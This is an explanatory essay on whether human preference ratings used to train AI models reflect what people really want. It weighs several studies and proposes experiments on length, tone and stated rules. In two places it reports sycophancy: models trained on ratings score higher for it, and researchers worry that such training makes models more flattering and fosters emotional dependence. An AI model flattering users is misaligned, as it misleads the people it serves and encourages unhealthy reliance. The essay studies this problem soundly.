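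The email study offers some evidence that people lack insight, but problems with its scenarios and coding weaken that evidence. Lai and colleagues also found that the mismatch was greatest among people who were uncomfortable with AI, but that group's average ranks (1.00 for urgency and 3.25 for effort) could come from as few as four people.

There is better evidence that length and tone influence choices. In PRISM-X, a model scored the two models trained on ratings half a point higher for sycophancy than the others, on a 10-point scale. Participants' ratings of conversations were about 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each point of sycophancy, after allowing for length. But they were 4.9 points higher for each point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content, and people may also choose longer replies for the information in them.

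People do not prefer more agreeable replies in every dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined replies to users' claims in the English part of Community Alignment. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest.

The email study also shows how easily researchers can ask about something other than the choice participants made. Participants chose which email they wanted AI to help with, but in the final survey they were asked what made an email "worth drafting". An urgent email may well be worth answering whether or not AI writes the answer. Some participants probably understood the question as intended, but others may have answered it literally.

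*Beyond Preferences* (2026) suggests that people's answers may depend on whether the question is general or specific. It counted keywords in PRISM's written instructions and in HelpSteer2, where annotators explain why they prefer particular replies. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the PRISM instructions but only 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words about fairness appeared in 11.5% and 0.7%. Words about directness were more common in HelpSteer2 (14.2%) than in PRISM (8.3%). Different people wrote the two sets of text, and keywords are a crude form of coding, so this does not prove that the question caused the difference. But it makes sense that people think about fairness when they imagine how a model should behave, and about whether it answered the question when they compare two replies.

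Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could show the woman two replies with the same information, one of them padded. If she kept choosing the padded one, length itself would be influencing her. They could also ask her for one rule about simple questions and another about complicated ones, then have her choose between replies to both kinds of question. If she followed both rules, her original instruction was just incomplete.

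If reply length predicts a rater's choices and her written request does not, she may lack insight into her own preferences, or the long replies may be swaying her. Predicting her choices cannot show which explanation is right. Lai and colleagues judged people's stated priorities by how well those priorities predicted their choices, which assumes that the choices show what people really want.

To test that assumption, researchers could tell her, "You said you wanted short answers, but you picked the longer reply in 12 of 15 cases." She might say that she does want the detail, or that she hadn't noticed and would rather have the short replies. Her answer could be wrong too, so they should also check which replies she reads to the end and which turn out to be useful.

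In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators chose between two responses and explained their choice before seeing an AI-written comparison, so they couldn't borrow their reasons from it. A model then checked which response each explanation argued for and whether its factual claims were supported. These checks can catch careless answers and invented details, but they can't catch a sincere explanation that is wrong.

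People's choices and written statements do not necessarily reflect their true preferences. They may choose a reply without noticing its mistakes, as users did in two of the 50 PRISM conversations that researchers checked. They may also write an instruction without thinking of cases where they would want an exception. What they like today may not serve them best in the long run, and Kirk and colleagues worry that training on immediate judgements will make models more flattering and encourage emotional dependence. Their experiment took participants 52 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether they would still prefer the same models after months of use.
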